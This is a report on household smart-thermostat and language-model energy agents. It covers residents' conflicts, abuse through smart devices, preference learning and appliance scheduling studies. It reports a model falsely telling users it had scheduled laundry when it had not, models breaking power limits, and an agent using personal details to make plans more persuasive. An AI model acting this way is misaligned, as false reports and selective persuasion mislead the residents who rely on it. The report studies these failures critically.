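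They also see some value in the arguments. Children in the study corrected their parents about waste, which helped families work out what their shared rules meant. But constant argument was also a burden, mostly for the mothers, who described reminding children as endless and tiring. The families were a narrow group. All had heterosexual parents, and most were relatively well off and lived in northern Taiwan, so the study can show how configuring a system gives someone power, but not how common this is elsewhere.

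### When one partner uses the home to control the other

All these proposals assume that residents can object safely. Coercive control is a pattern of dominating another person through surveillance, threats and restrictions on everyday life. Home devices can let the controlling person keep doing this while away. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, report that abusers use smart thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers to spy on and harass their victims. A partner with the app can overheat a bedroom from another city, then deny having changed the setting.

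Much abuse involving technology requires no hacking. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) covers a German survey of 175 people who work in shelters and advice services for women. They estimated that roughly half of their clients from the previous four weeks had suffered abuse that involved technology. The most common forms included signing in to the woman's accounts and using her phone. Trackers and secret monitoring software were much less common. The survey covered phones and accounts in general, but a home system that lets the owner see and change everything creates the same kind of opportunity for abuse.

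An account log is especially useful to a controlling partner because it can show when someone came home, which door they opened and when they turned up the heating. Each entry is harmless between equals, but a controlling partner can demand an explanation for every one. The proposal by Hong and colleagues to show who made an override would help the wife with the water heater make her case, but in an abusive home it would give the abuser a list of each time his partner disobeyed him.

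The log could also help a victim prove what happened, if she can get it. The abuser often set up the account, so he may be able to read the log, delete it or remove her access. Jennifer Becker, a lawyer at the women's rights group Legal Momentum, warned that if a victim switches off a device, the abuser can see that it is off and may become more violent. For the same reason, *Digital abuse by partners and family members* advises planning for safety before changing any settings. A restraining order can cover smart home accounts, including ones the victim doesn't know about, if she asks the judge to include them. Advocates have begun to teach emergency responders this, but Becker said many people don't yet know to ask.

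Surveillance between partners isn't always part of a pattern of abuse. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) mentions parents who check the baby monitor while travelling to see whether their partner has put the baby to bed properly. A designer can't tell from the software whether such a parent is worried or controlling, so it is safer to limit what any one resident can learn or do by default. For instance, a wall dial could work without an account, leave no named record and override commands from outside the home. Door locks need a different balance, because parents may have good reason to know that a small child has opened the front door at night.

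None of the five rules protects a victim of coercive control. Owner priority gives control of the thermostat to whoever set it up, and a vote means little if one person is afraid to ask for what she wants. Even a neutral mediator would do harm by seeking a compromise between her needs and her abuser's demands.

### How much to automate

The argument for resolving disagreements automatically is that talking takes effort and can make things worse. Chaki and Bouguettaya cite earlier research that negotiating over shared devices can cause tension and stress. Some of the Taiwanese families felt the same way. A father who had automated much of his home said "the best way is no communication", and one boy thought a robot would be better than his mother at reminding him about the air conditioner "because it is not a person".

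There is little evidence that automatic resolution makes households happier. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) reports an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 from 36 users of a prototype home assistant, and users felt that it helped their families avoid conflict. But the ten-question survey behind that rating covered usability and effectiveness, and it can't show whether families argued less than they would have without the assistant. Chaki and Bouguettaya found that their method scored better than the average and least-misery methods, but they tested it by merging records from people who lived alone and treating film ratings as channel preferences, so no one experienced the compromises it chose. Scores also fell as the number of residents rose from two to four.

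A home system that uses a language model still needs a rule for settling disagreements. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on simulated workplace tasks with several users and found that leading models often failed to keep stable priorities when instructions conflicted. The tests specified which users had more authority, such as a chief executive over an engineer. Most families have no such ranking, and a model that invented one would be making a decision that belongs to the family.

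A home system can reasonably automate small, reversible choices once residents have agreed on how to make them. As one of the Taiwanese mothers said of the air conditioner, "First, we have to agree." Three adults who disagree by a degree or two could use the median of their preferred temperatures, with a minimum for anyone who is ill, and a couple could take turns. Residents should choose the rule themselves, and each should be able to reopen the question without borrowing someone else's phone.

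## What overrides and past behaviour reveal about preferences

Thermostat software has to estimate how much residents value comfort from the changes they make to the temperature, because few will tell it that avoiding an hour at one degree too warm is worth 30 cents to them. An override is useful evidence because the resident usually gives something up to get what she wants. But people override for many reasons, and a controller that infers the wrong one may repeat its mistake every day.

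### One override, step by step

On the hot afternoon in the earlier example, the controller lets the home reach 26 °C, and a resident who prefers 24 °C turns the thermostat down to that temperature. Over the hour, this adds 60 cents to the bill and removes two degree-hours of discomfort. If she knew the cost, avoiding a degree-hour of discomfort is worth at least 30 cents to her. It could be worth 31 cents or $5, since she would have made the same choice either way.

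The controller can infer an upper limit only when she decides not to pay. Suppose the price of electricity doubles the next day, so the same change would cost $1.20, and she leaves the home at 26 °C. A degree-hour is then worth at most 60 cents to her, assuming her preferences haven't changed overnight.

Even the lower limit depends on how the engineer measures discomfort. The resident also rejected 25 °C, which would have saved her 20 cents compared with 24 °C. If discomfort grows with the square of the temperature difference, rejecting 26 °C shows that she values avoiding a unit of discomfort at 15 cents or more, but rejecting 25 °C raises that minimum to 20 cents.

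People don't choose this precisely, so learning software often works with probabilities. Goubko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Learning of Consumer Preferences for Residential Demand Response*, describe a method that records each choice along with the cost of every alternative. For each possible set of preferences, the software calculates how much better off the person would have been with another option. The larger that loss, the less likely those preferences become:

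New probability ∝ old probability × e^(−γ × loss)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and γ sets how strongly the controller penalises preferences that don't fit the choice. Suppose the controller considers four possible values for a degree-hour, all equally likely at first, and γ is 5 per dollar. If the true value were 10 cents, the resident would have paid 60 cents for comfort worth 20, a loss of 40 cents. The controller multiplies the probability of that value by e^(−2), or about 0.14, and then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

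| Value of a degree-hour | At first | After she pays 60 cents for 24 °C | After she declines to pay $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 20 cents | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| 40 cents | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| 80 cents | 25% | 40% | 8% |

After the override, 40 and 80 cents are still equally likely. Only the evidence from the second day distinguishes them, and it is weaker than it looks in the table, because the resident may not have noticed the temperature or may have thought she couldn't change it, as some of the Delaware students did.

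Goubko and colleagues tested their method on a breadmaker, whose owner has to choose between fresh bread at breakfast and cheap electricity at night. The method predicted the chosen finish time to within 0.39 hours on average, compared with 0.58 for the best standard method. The owner was simulated and always weighed the costs. The researchers also sketched a display that would show real owners the cost of each finish time. Without a similar display on her thermostat, the resident may not have known that she was spending 60 cents.

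### Learning from comparisons and demonstrations

A controller can also ask people what they prefer. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The software fits a reward model that gives higher scores to the preferred examples, then trains the controller to increase that score. A common formula for the probability that someone prefers A to B is:

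P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

U is each option's score. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by two points has an 88% chance, so the model allows for some inconsistent answers.

People can't always choose between two options. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) lets them express no preference, but it uses the same label whether the options are equal or the judgment is unclear. The woman who couldn't choose between the room plan and the whole-house plan would get that label. Software that treats it as a tie would expect an extra dollar of savings to settle her choice, but Chang denies that it would.

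*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Shi and Jones, 2025) describes software that needs to ask the occupant only once a day whether they preferred today or yesterday. The software used the answers and the outdoor temperature to adjust a heating controller's minimum daytime temperature and the electricity price above which the controller would let the building get cooler. Over two months, the software cut costs by up to 18.6% for one occupant and improved comfort by up to 23% for another, compared with a standard controller.

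The building and both occupants were simulated. One cared only about cost and the other only about comfort, so neither had to weigh cost against comfort. The comfort-minded occupant's answers came from a formula based partly on Fanger's model, which often fails to predict how real people feel. The software also had to experiment. One day it tried a higher minimum temperature, which increased the bill that a real household would have had to pay.

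Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from people's behaviour instead of their answers to questions. It looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. For example, if someone always precools the bedroom before an expensive hour, the software looks for weights on comfort and cost that would make precooling the best choice.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, combined this approach with comparisons in a toy thermostat with three temperatures and three actions. The simulated person gave energy a weight of 0.3 and comfort 0.7. The software's average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768, which the researchers describe as highly accurate. But the trade-off depends on the ratio between the weights, and the software overestimated the ratio of comfort to energy by about 42%.

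They also warn that passively collected data may not reveal the weights if the examples are too similar. A household with a flat electricity tariff may face almost the same trade-off every evening. A hundred overrides would then confirm that a degree-hour is worth at least 30 cents to the household, but not show whether it is worth 60.

The "expert" behaviour in these studies doesn't always come from a person. In *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management*, He, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained their software on decisions made by an optimisation program. Training on those decisions can teach one controller to imitate another, but it provides no evidence of what residents want. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) did use participants' data to model their temperature preferences, but its controllers never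 operated real heating or cooling.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a 30-day test of a learning controller with real occupants. The controller improved energy performance by about 21% after accounting for outdoor temperature, with an uncertainty range of 3% to 38%. Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and did so three times. The first complaint came on the second day, after the home had become colder, and the controller quickly gave comfort more priority. This is evidence that a controller can respond to people, but three complaints are too few to establish exactly how much weight the occupants gave to comfort.

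### When residents override an efficient schedule

Two randomised trials in California tested whether smart thermostats save energy in real homes. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (working paper, 2022, revised 2024), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues studied 1,385 volunteer households. About half were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat, and the rest kept their old one. The researchers analysed more than 16 million electricity and gas readings covering 18 months.

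There was little evidence that the thermostats saved energy. In the most detailed analysis, they reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering estimates had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas in such homes. The gas result is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving, but the electricity result is not, with a 95% range from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 4%.

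Brandon and colleagues conclude from almost four million system events in 372 of the homes that residents' behaviour cancelled out the savings. Residents programmed fairly efficient schedules, with average settings of about 26 °C for cooling and 18 °C for heating. But they overrode those schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually making the home cooler in summer or warmer in winter.

The trials provide stronger evidence that the thermostats didn't produce savings than that overrides were the reason, because the researchers randomised who was offered a thermostat, not how people used it. In the northern trial, the 10% of households with the most frequent overrides used about 32% more gas than the control group, but those households may have differed in other ways. Households that overrode less often didn't use significantly less gas than the control group. Households that programmed more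 settings than the median used about 8% less, but the researchers caution against treating this difference as causal.

The schedules also don't necessarily show what residents wanted. When people chose their settings, the thermostat's software compared them with those of similar households and rated their efficiency. It also offered to make a temporary change permanent, but only if the change saved energy. A resident who turned the air conditioner up to 27 °C would get that offer, but not one who turned it down to 24 °C. A controller that learned from the resulting schedules would wrongly attribute some of the designers' preference for efficiency to the residents.

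Automation can still save energy at particular times. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021) randomly encouraged households to turn on a feature that responds to electricity prices. The feature reduced air conditioning during the most expensive afternoon hours, but homes became warmer than residents preferred. According to Georgia Tech (2024), the study included more than 2,100 ecobee users in the Toronto area. Such results show that residents accepted the warmer temperature, or at least didn't undo it, but not that they thought the saving was worth the discomfort.

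### The forgotten hold

An override can also last much longer than the reason for it. In *The Impact of Climate Change* (*Management Science*, 2026), Blair, Alizamir and Wang used ecobee thermostat data to compare households in the same city. They found that some kinds of automation were associated with higher energy use and others with lower use.

Households that let the thermostat switch automatically between heating and cooling used more energy. Alizamir explained to UVA Darden, his business school, that people who switch modes by hand tend to turn the system off in spring and autumn, while an automatic system keeps alternating between heating and cooling. Households with programmed schedules used less energy because the schedules reduced heating or cooling at night and when people were out.

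Residents could interrupt a schedule with a "hold", which keeps the temperature they choose. Residents who often used holds tended to stay at the new temperature for a long time and return only partway to the original one. Alizamir attributes this to people forgetting to cancel the hold. In the hot-hour example, a hold at 24 °C costs an extra 60 cents on the first afternoon, but $18 if it lasts through 30 similar afternoons. A controller that treats each afternoon as a new choice would count one decision 30 times and assign high confidence to a preference the resident may have forgotten expressing.

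The households chose their own settings, so the study can't show how much of the difference automation caused. People who use a hold may want more cooling, and a long hold isn't necessarily a forgotten one. Alizamir suggests reminders or an automatic return to the schedule. These could help distinguish the cases, since a resident who restores 24 °C every time the hold expires probably wants that temperature.

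### Why someone might choose 24 °C

The simplest explanation is that the resident prefers 24 °C and considers it worth the cost. Repeated overrides support this, especially if she makes them at different prices and knows what they cost. But preferences can also change with the season. Ge and Ho (2017), in *Energy Consumption and Habit Formation*, used data from more than 60,000 thermostats and found that people's preferred indoor temperatures adapt to the weather outside, so a weight the system learned in May may be wrong by August.

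An override may reflect a passing impulse. Someone who has just walked home in the heat can want a much colder room for ten minutes than for the rest of the evening. If she turns the temperature down when she arrives and back up once she has cooled down, the first change shows how she feels on arriving home. That could justify a little precooling, but not a colder house all evening.

An override may also be a mistake. In *How ecobee's Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role* (Gill and Arcilla, 2026), Blair says that people often lower the setting because they think the room will cool faster. It usually won't, since an ordinary air conditioner cools at the same rate whether the target is 24 or 20 °C. A resident who chooses 20 °C for this reason wants to reach 24 °C sooner, so a controller that learns to hold 20 °C will make the room colder than she wants.

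People may override a heating schedule because their circumstances have changed. Some of the Californian households set the heating to about 13 °C each morning and overrode it at varying times in the afternoon or evening. Brandon and colleagues suggest that they left at a regular time but came home at different times. If so, they overrode the schedule because they were home, which doesn't mean the schedule was wrong.

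Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, found similar problems among people living with a Nest. They interviewed 23 participants, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. The thermostat couldn't recognise the intentions behind people's actions, and some participants developed workarounds. Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", so that a resident could, for example, turn up the heat for a sick child without teaching the thermostat to do it every night.

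Finally, someone else may have turned the temperature down. Brandon and colleagues' records didn't show which resident made a change. If Carol leaves the room at 26 °C and Ana later chooses 24 °C, the log looks the same as if one person had changed her mind. A controller that averages their behaviour would learn a weight that matches neither person's preferences and resolve their disagreement without consulting them.

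How much the controller should learn from an override depends on which of these explanations is correct. If it assigns a 50% probability to the override revealing nothing about the value of comfort, its estimates should move only halfway from the first column of the table to the second. The probability that a degree-hour is worth 10 cents then falls to 15% instead of 5%, so a single mistaken tap distorts the estimates less.

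### A long-term goal against a present request

Suppose the resident tells the system in May that she wants to keep her summer bill below $200, then asks for 24 °C in July. Both the goal and the request are evidence of what she wants. She set the goal at a calmer moment, when she could think about the whole summer. But her July request reflects how the room feels now, and she may have learned since May that 26 °C is too warm for her.

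The 30-day field test shows why a stated preference shouldn't automatically take priority. When the occupants made their second and third complaints, the home was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred at that time of day. A controller that relied only on the stated preference would have treated those complaints as errors.

The controller can usually respect both the override and the resident's $200 goal by following the override now and leaving the long-term schedule unchanged. One hour at 24 °C costs only 60 cents, so refusing it would cause discomfort for almost no benefit. A forgotten hold threatens the goal much more, and returning to the schedule the next day would prevent most of the extra cost. If the resident keeps making the same override, the system should ask whether she wants to change the schedule or the goal.

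The system may be justified in going further if she has asked it to help her resist impulses. For example, she might want it to wait ten minutes before cooling below 25 °C because she knows she tends to overreact when she comes in from the heat. The delay would be her choice, and she could still cancel it if she felt ill. A maker shouldn't infer such a request just because she bought an energy-saving thermostat, since she may have bought it to control the heating from her phone.

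A long-term goal also applies only to the person who set it, so Ana's wish for a low bill is no reason to delay Carol's request for a warmer room. A maker that advertises savings has an interest in treating overrides as impulses. The Behavioural Insights Team (2017), which evaluated Nest thermostats in Britain, describes them as learning heating preferences but also aiming for the most efficient schedule that keeps people comfortable. Residents can reasonably ask which of those aims determines how the thermostat interprets their changes.

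### Why better guesses need longer records

A controller needs many observations to tell a lasting preference from a one-off choice. In Cherukuri and Lala's analysis, the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. At one comparison a day, a controller that had learned for two months would need about six more months to halve its error, even if the resident's preferences stayed the same.

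More temperature readings may not explain why someone changes the heating. An opinion article by BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives the hypothetical example of a couple whose friend Zoe is coming on Friday. To choose the right heating, the thermostat would need their calendar and information about who Zoe is and whether she is staying the night. Separating one partner's overrides from the other's would require a record of who made each change, which a controlling partner could misuse. The household could limit how long the system stores these records, but the system would then have less evidence for telling a habit from an exception.

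## How language-model agents turn requests into household decisions

A resident can also say what she wants, which is quicker than waiting months for a controller to learn it from her overrides. A large language model, software trained on large amounts of text to write replies, can turn an ordinary sentence into settings for a thermostat or washing machine. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a price feed and the appliances' controls, and let it choose which to use. Simple versions are already on sale. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, reported that Google's home assistant could now carry out a media command and another kind of command from a single request.

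People leave a lot out when they speak, and the agent has to fill in the missing details before it can change anything in the house.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a parent says at 6 pm, "Keep the baby's room cool but don't spend much." The figures in this example are invented.

The agent first has to work out which room is the baby's, when the baby will be in it and what temperature counts as cool. *PEC-Home* (2026) tested models on household commands at four levels of detail, in homes where residents had different preferences. A small Llama model got 45% of the most detailed commands right and less than 1% of the least detailed. It got 8% right at the second most detailed level, but 72% when software first retrieved relevant information for it. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), another test of home agents, models became less reliable as homes grew more complex, apparently because there were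 more rooms, devices and limits to consider. In the nursery example, the agent finds a 7 pm bedtime in the household's routine and takes "cool" to mean 23 °C.

The agent then calls its price and weather tools. Electricity costs 40 cents per kWh until 9 pm and 15 cents afterwards, and the forecast is for a hot evening followed by a cool night. The difficult hours are therefore 7 to 9 pm. Holding the nursery at 23 °C during those hours would use 2 kWh and cost 80 cents, while 25 °C would use 0.8 kWh and cost 32 cents. These estimates may be wrong. In a study by He and Jazizadeh (2025), a prototype language-model agent for managing energy in buildings was tested on 120 questions and requests about real homes' data. It was 86% accurate at controlling devices but only 49% accurate at estimating costs.

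The agent proposes 25 °C until 9 pm and 23 °C after that. In choosing this plan, it assigns a weight to comfort against cost that nobody stated. The warmer plan saves 48 cents and adds four degree-hours, so the agent has valued a degree-hour in the nursery at no more than 12 cents. The parent only said "don't spend much", which could allow the cooler plan at 80 cents as well as the warmer one at 32. If she had knowingly paid 30 cents per degree-hour for her own comfort the day before, she would probably have chosen the cooler plan.

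Software then checks the plan against fixed limits, such as the highest nursery temperature the parents allow and the most power the home can draw while the car is charging. If the plan passes, the agent sends the settings to the air conditioner and tells the parent what it has done.

A home agent could ask a resident about her preferences before acting, although her answer might not contain a number. In a sample conversation from *LILO* (2025), a model asks which aspects of thermal comfort matter most, and the reply is that avoiding draughts and avoiding a warm ceiling are "a bit more important" than the rest. The software still has to work out how much extra weight to give those two.

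According to *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), the language model usually just converts the request into a command, a schedule or a parameter, and a conventional controller does the rest. The relative weight of goals such as comfort and energy use is then at least a number that an engineer can look up. If the model chooses the schedule itself, the system may contain no such number.

### An earlier design with four agents

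*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes a system in which a language model runs the whole process from request to schedule. An orchestrator agent reads the request, fetches Austrian electricity prices and passes the work to three specialist agents, one each for the washing machine, dishwasher and car charger. Each specialist uses a tool to add up the cost of every possible running period, then recommends one. The orchestrator then finalizes the schedules.

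The orchestrator could also read the household's Google Calendar. It used a weekday entry titled "Working Hours - in Office", which ran from 8 am to 6 pm, to infer when the car had to be ready. This saves the resident from typing in a deadline, but the inference could be wrong if she leaves early to drop off a child or takes the train instead. It also gives the energy system access to her calendar.

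The researchers ran each test five times on each of three models. All three found the cheapest time to run the washing machine every time. When the request covered all three appliances, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in all five runs, Qwen-3-32B in one and GPT-OSS-120B in none. The models also had trouble with a simple question about which three hours of the day were most expensive. None used the calculation tool until the researchers told them to. Llama then used it in every run but still gave the wrong answer each time, until the instructions explained how to read the result.

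### Five models against an exact optimiser

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), most of them at Coventry University, used a single agent with six tools to schedule the same three appliances. Four tools supplied half-hourly British prices, weather forecasts, expected solar output and the cheapest start times. The fifth committed an appliance to a start time, and the sixth reported that no schedule could meet the request. The researchers compared five language models with an exact optimiser, a program that finds the cheapest schedule within set limits.

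On 12 days of real prices with no conflicting demands, the models did very well if they could call tools in a structured format. Four of them scheduled every appliance in every run, and the fifth did so in 97% of runs. The median schedule cost the same as the optimiser's for four models and 0.01% more for the other. Some schedules were far more expensive, and the worst, from Qwen-3, cost 123% more than the best one. In a separate one-week test, three of the models produced bills of £24.63 to £25.00, compared with £24.10 for the optimiser and £51.27 for a timer that started everything at midnight.

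The format of the tool calls strongly affected the results. When the models had to write them as ordinary text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only half of its runs. In most of its failures with a single appliance, it called no tool but told the user that it had scheduled the job, so the resident would not find out until the next morning that the laundry had not been done.

The researchers then wrote 13 scenarios in which saving money conflicted with a deadline or power limit, instructions contradicted each other, the request was impossible, or a tool failed. They ran each scenario with a basic prompt and with a fuller prompt that told the model to put fixed limits ahead of cost and to report impossible requests. The arrows in the table show the change from the basic prompt to the fuller one.

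| Model | Followed the rules overall | Kept within a 9 kW limit | Had the car ready for 5:30 am despite a conflicting instruction | Reported impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 100% → 100% | 33% → 100% | 100% → 83% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 17% → 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 50% → 100% |
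| Llama-3.3 70B | 50% | 50% → 67% | 67% → 0% | 50% → 0% |

GPT-4o-mini had matched the optimiser in every run on the ordinary days, at the lowest price per schedule, but here it broke the power limit every time. Its invalid schedules cost less than any schedule that obeyed the rules, so a maker that compared models only on electricity bills could easily choose this one.

In another scenario, the car had to be ready by 6:30 am with no time to spare. Claude and Gemini both stated the deadline correctly but set a start time half an hour too late, and a resident who read the explanation would have had no reason to object.

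Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend a separate deterministic checker, a program with fixed rules that always gives the same result for the same schedule. After the model commits a schedule and before any appliance starts, the program would check running times, deadlines, calendar entries and power limits, and look for missing or duplicate jobs. The system would reject an invalid schedule or pass it to an optimiser for repair. Newer models may well fail less often, but the case for a checker doesn't depend on how often they fail. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably prevent the errors, and a program that can solve a whole day's schedule in under a second can check one without a noticeable delay.

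The checker wouldn't settle the nursery question, since 23 °C and 25 °C both pass. It can enforce a limit someone has entered, but it can't determine whether 12 cents is the right value for a degree-hour. The Coventry study couldn't test this either, because it left out heating, cooling and comfort.

Evidence on how language-model agents make household decisions is limited. Much of the work listed in the review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) took place only in simulation or a laboratory. One exception, a trial in a real office with 30 workers, reported energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% gain in comfort. Office workers don't pay the electricity bill, so the trial can't show how an agent should weigh a family's comfort against its electricity costs.

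### What models choose when nobody states a weight

Tests outside the home suggest that how an agent weighs money against comfort depends heavily on the model. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act for someone who had just arrived at an appointment and could get a partial refund for waiting. The prompt didn't say what the person's time was worth. The researchers used the models' yes and no answers to work out the payment at which each was equally likely to accept or refuse an hour's wait. That payment ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the user made the same request in the first person, it rose to €1.19 for Gemini and fell to €6.74 for Claude. In at least one scenario, most of the models also tended to undervalue or refuse free money, such as a reward for waiting zero minutes.

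*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) put the question about waiting to five newer models and varied the user's country. All five set the highest average price for Europeans, and four set the lowest for Africans. GLM-5.2 accepted about $6.30 for a European's hour and $1.10 for an African's. Wages differ between countries, so some variation may be reasonable. But a parent who asks for a cool nursery hasn't agreed to let the country she lives in determine how much her family's comfort is worth. The prompt's wording still mattered. One version led Mistral-Large-3 to give $25, the highest amount on offer, for every country.

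Even models from the same family can spend money differently. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels on identical tasks, and the average nightly price of each model's choices ranged from $247 to $393. Kireyev estimated that GPT-5.4 would pay an extra $107 for one more point in guest reviews, while the smaller Mini version would pay $222 and the smallest, Nano, $500. If home agents behave similarly, a maker that switches to a smaller model to cut its own costs could change how a household's money is spent, even if no setting in the app changes.

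Language-model agents do little to protect privacy unless someone asks them to. *ToolMinimize* (2026) examined what three older models put into their tool calls on 20 realistic tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models shared unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of cases. Explicit instructions to share less, with examples, reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. In the nursery case, the weather service needs a rough location but doesn't need to know that there is a baby. Running the model inside the home, as *Trail* (2026) does, wouldn't by itself stop an agent from sending that detail to an outside service.

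None of these tests covers trade-offs between comfort, cost and privacy in a home, and the price a model puts on an hour in a waiting room may be a poor guide to the price it puts on a warm bedroom. But models clearly don't share a sensible default that a maker can rely on, so the maker would have to measure its own agent's trade-offs, and measure them again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

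### Asking the household before acting

*EnergyBridge* requires residents' consent before the agent carries out a plan. A virtual power plant asks a home to use less electricity (between 6 and 7 pm in the main test). The agent estimates how much the home can cut and uses conventional control programs to produce possible plans. It then chooses one and adjusts it using a four-question survey, the residents' calendars and their feedback on earlier events. The residents see the plan and an explanation, and can accept it, ask for changes or reject it. If they reject it, the home follows its ordinary routine, so a refusal takes effect on the day, unlike in a utility programme with mandatory events.

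The main test ran each of five control methods through 70 events over seven days, using five simulated households of three to five people in building models for Tianjin and Berlin. A language model played each resident from a description of their routine, tolerance for discomfort, sensitivity to price and trust in automation. The EnergyBridge agent cut electricity use during the event hour from about 5.5 kWh under the ordinary routine to 1.6 kWh, and cut the day's cost by about 13%. The simulated households also accepted its plans more often than any other method's.

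The language model estimated how likely each resident was to accept a plan. The software averaged these probabilities and made a random draw, using the average as the chance that the household consented. If two residents are 90% likely to accept and the third only 10%, the plan has a 63% chance of going ahead for all three. Fewer plans would go ahead if every resident had to agree.

To test whether the simulated residents were realistic, the researchers recruited 584 people. Each played one of six assigned roles, such as a caregiver or someone sensitive to prices, and judged plans from three methods for the same event in Tianjin without knowing which method had produced each plan. The methods included a conventional controller that plans ahead and HEMA, an existing home assistant built on language models.

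| Method | Plans accepted by human role-players |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 25.7% |
| HEMA | 45.2% |
| EnergyBridge agent | 72.1% |

The language model ranked the three methods in the same order as people did, and its acceptance rates differed from theirs by 5.3 percentage points on average. The EnergyBridge agent also beat HEMA in every role, with margins ranging from 15.5 points for price-sensitive residents to 37.4 points for caregivers.

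That is good evidence that the simulator can predict how people will judge these plans when they play the same roles, but weaker evidence about real consent. The respondents did not have to sit in the warmer room or wait for hot water, and a 25-year-old playing a caregiver may not know what a caregiver would refuse. All respondents were 20 to 55 years old, so none belonged to the age group most at risk from heat.

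### Better information or stronger persuasion

The researchers also tested which parts of the agent led households to accept. They replayed events with the same physical plan, household and random draw, removing one component at a time.

| What the agent used | Simulated acceptance |
|---|---|
| Everything | 77.1% |
| No memory of earlier feedback | 65.7% |
| No calendar | 54.3% |
| No household profile from the survey | 45.7% |
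| A generic explanation instead of a personalised one | 37.1% |

Changing only the explanation cut acceptance by 40 percentage points, although appliance schedules and room temperatures would have been the same. All five percentages match whole numbers of events out of 35. If the sample was 35 events, the 40-point difference comes from 14 decisions.

On one reading, the personalised explanation gave residents better information. A caregiver who reads that the water will be hot by 8 pm, in time for her mother's bath, can see that the plan suits her. With a generic message about supporting the grid, she has to guess whether it does, so refusing is sensible. The extra acceptances would then be better informed than the refusals they replaced.

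Alternatively, the agent may have used what it knew about the residents to make the same plan sound more attractive. *EnergyBridge* describes the explanations as a way to address individual concerns and improve acceptance, so persuasion was at least part of their purpose. An agent can persuade without saying anything false, for example by mentioning the bath and leaving out the hot bedroom. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that explanations designed to mislead can be more persuasive than accurate ones. It also cites studies in which logical, unemotional messages from language models worked better than emotional ones, so a persuasive message may look like an informative one.

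The simulated residents' instructions drew attention to how specific an explanation was, which may have caused some of the drop for generic messages. The 584 people judged whole methods rather than different explanations of one plan, so their answers don't confirm the 40-point difference.

Better plans may not account for all of the agent's success. In a separate one-day simulation without the consent step, its plan scored highest for satisfaction in only one of four cases. A conventional method that combined fixed rules with an optimiser scored higher than the agent in two of the others.

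The operator of a virtual power plant has a strong interest in persuading residents, because it can't sell a reduction they refuse. In another simulated test, the rules-and-optimiser method predicted its reductions accurately in 93.8% of accepted events, but households accepted so few that only 21.4% of requests produced a dependable reduction. With the EnergyBridge agent, 64.3% did. An engineer could raise that figure by improving the plans or by making the agent more persuasive, and the second probably takes less work.

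*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes an agent that wrote to participants every week about their electricity and hot water use. Each message combined a usage report, a personal suggestion, a scenario for changing behaviour and an everyday equivalent of the savings. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it went out. This check was sensible, but a safe suggestion can still pressure someone into a trade-off they would regret.

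An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the plan and the explanation independently. Some plans would suit the residents and others wouldn't, and each would come with either a generic or a personalised explanation. Suppose residents accept half of both kinds of plan when the explanation is generic. If personalised explanations help residents judge the plans, acceptance might rise to 80% for the suitable plans and fall to 20% for the unsuitable ones. If the explanations only persuade, acceptance would rise to 80% for both.

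A third version could present the same personal facts as a plain list. If the list worked as well as the tailored message, the effect would come from the facts, not the wording. The residents would have to judge plans for their own homes and then live through them, because the best way to find out whether a plan suited someone is to ask her the next morning whether she would accept it again.

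## How residents can see and change the trade-off

When a controller lets a home warm to 26 °C, the resident needs to know what benefit this brought and how to reverse it. Her system may offer a slider, a choice of plans, fixed limits, temporary exceptions or an off switch. These controls change different things in the software, and each can mislead her about what she has changed.

### Five ways to adjust a controller

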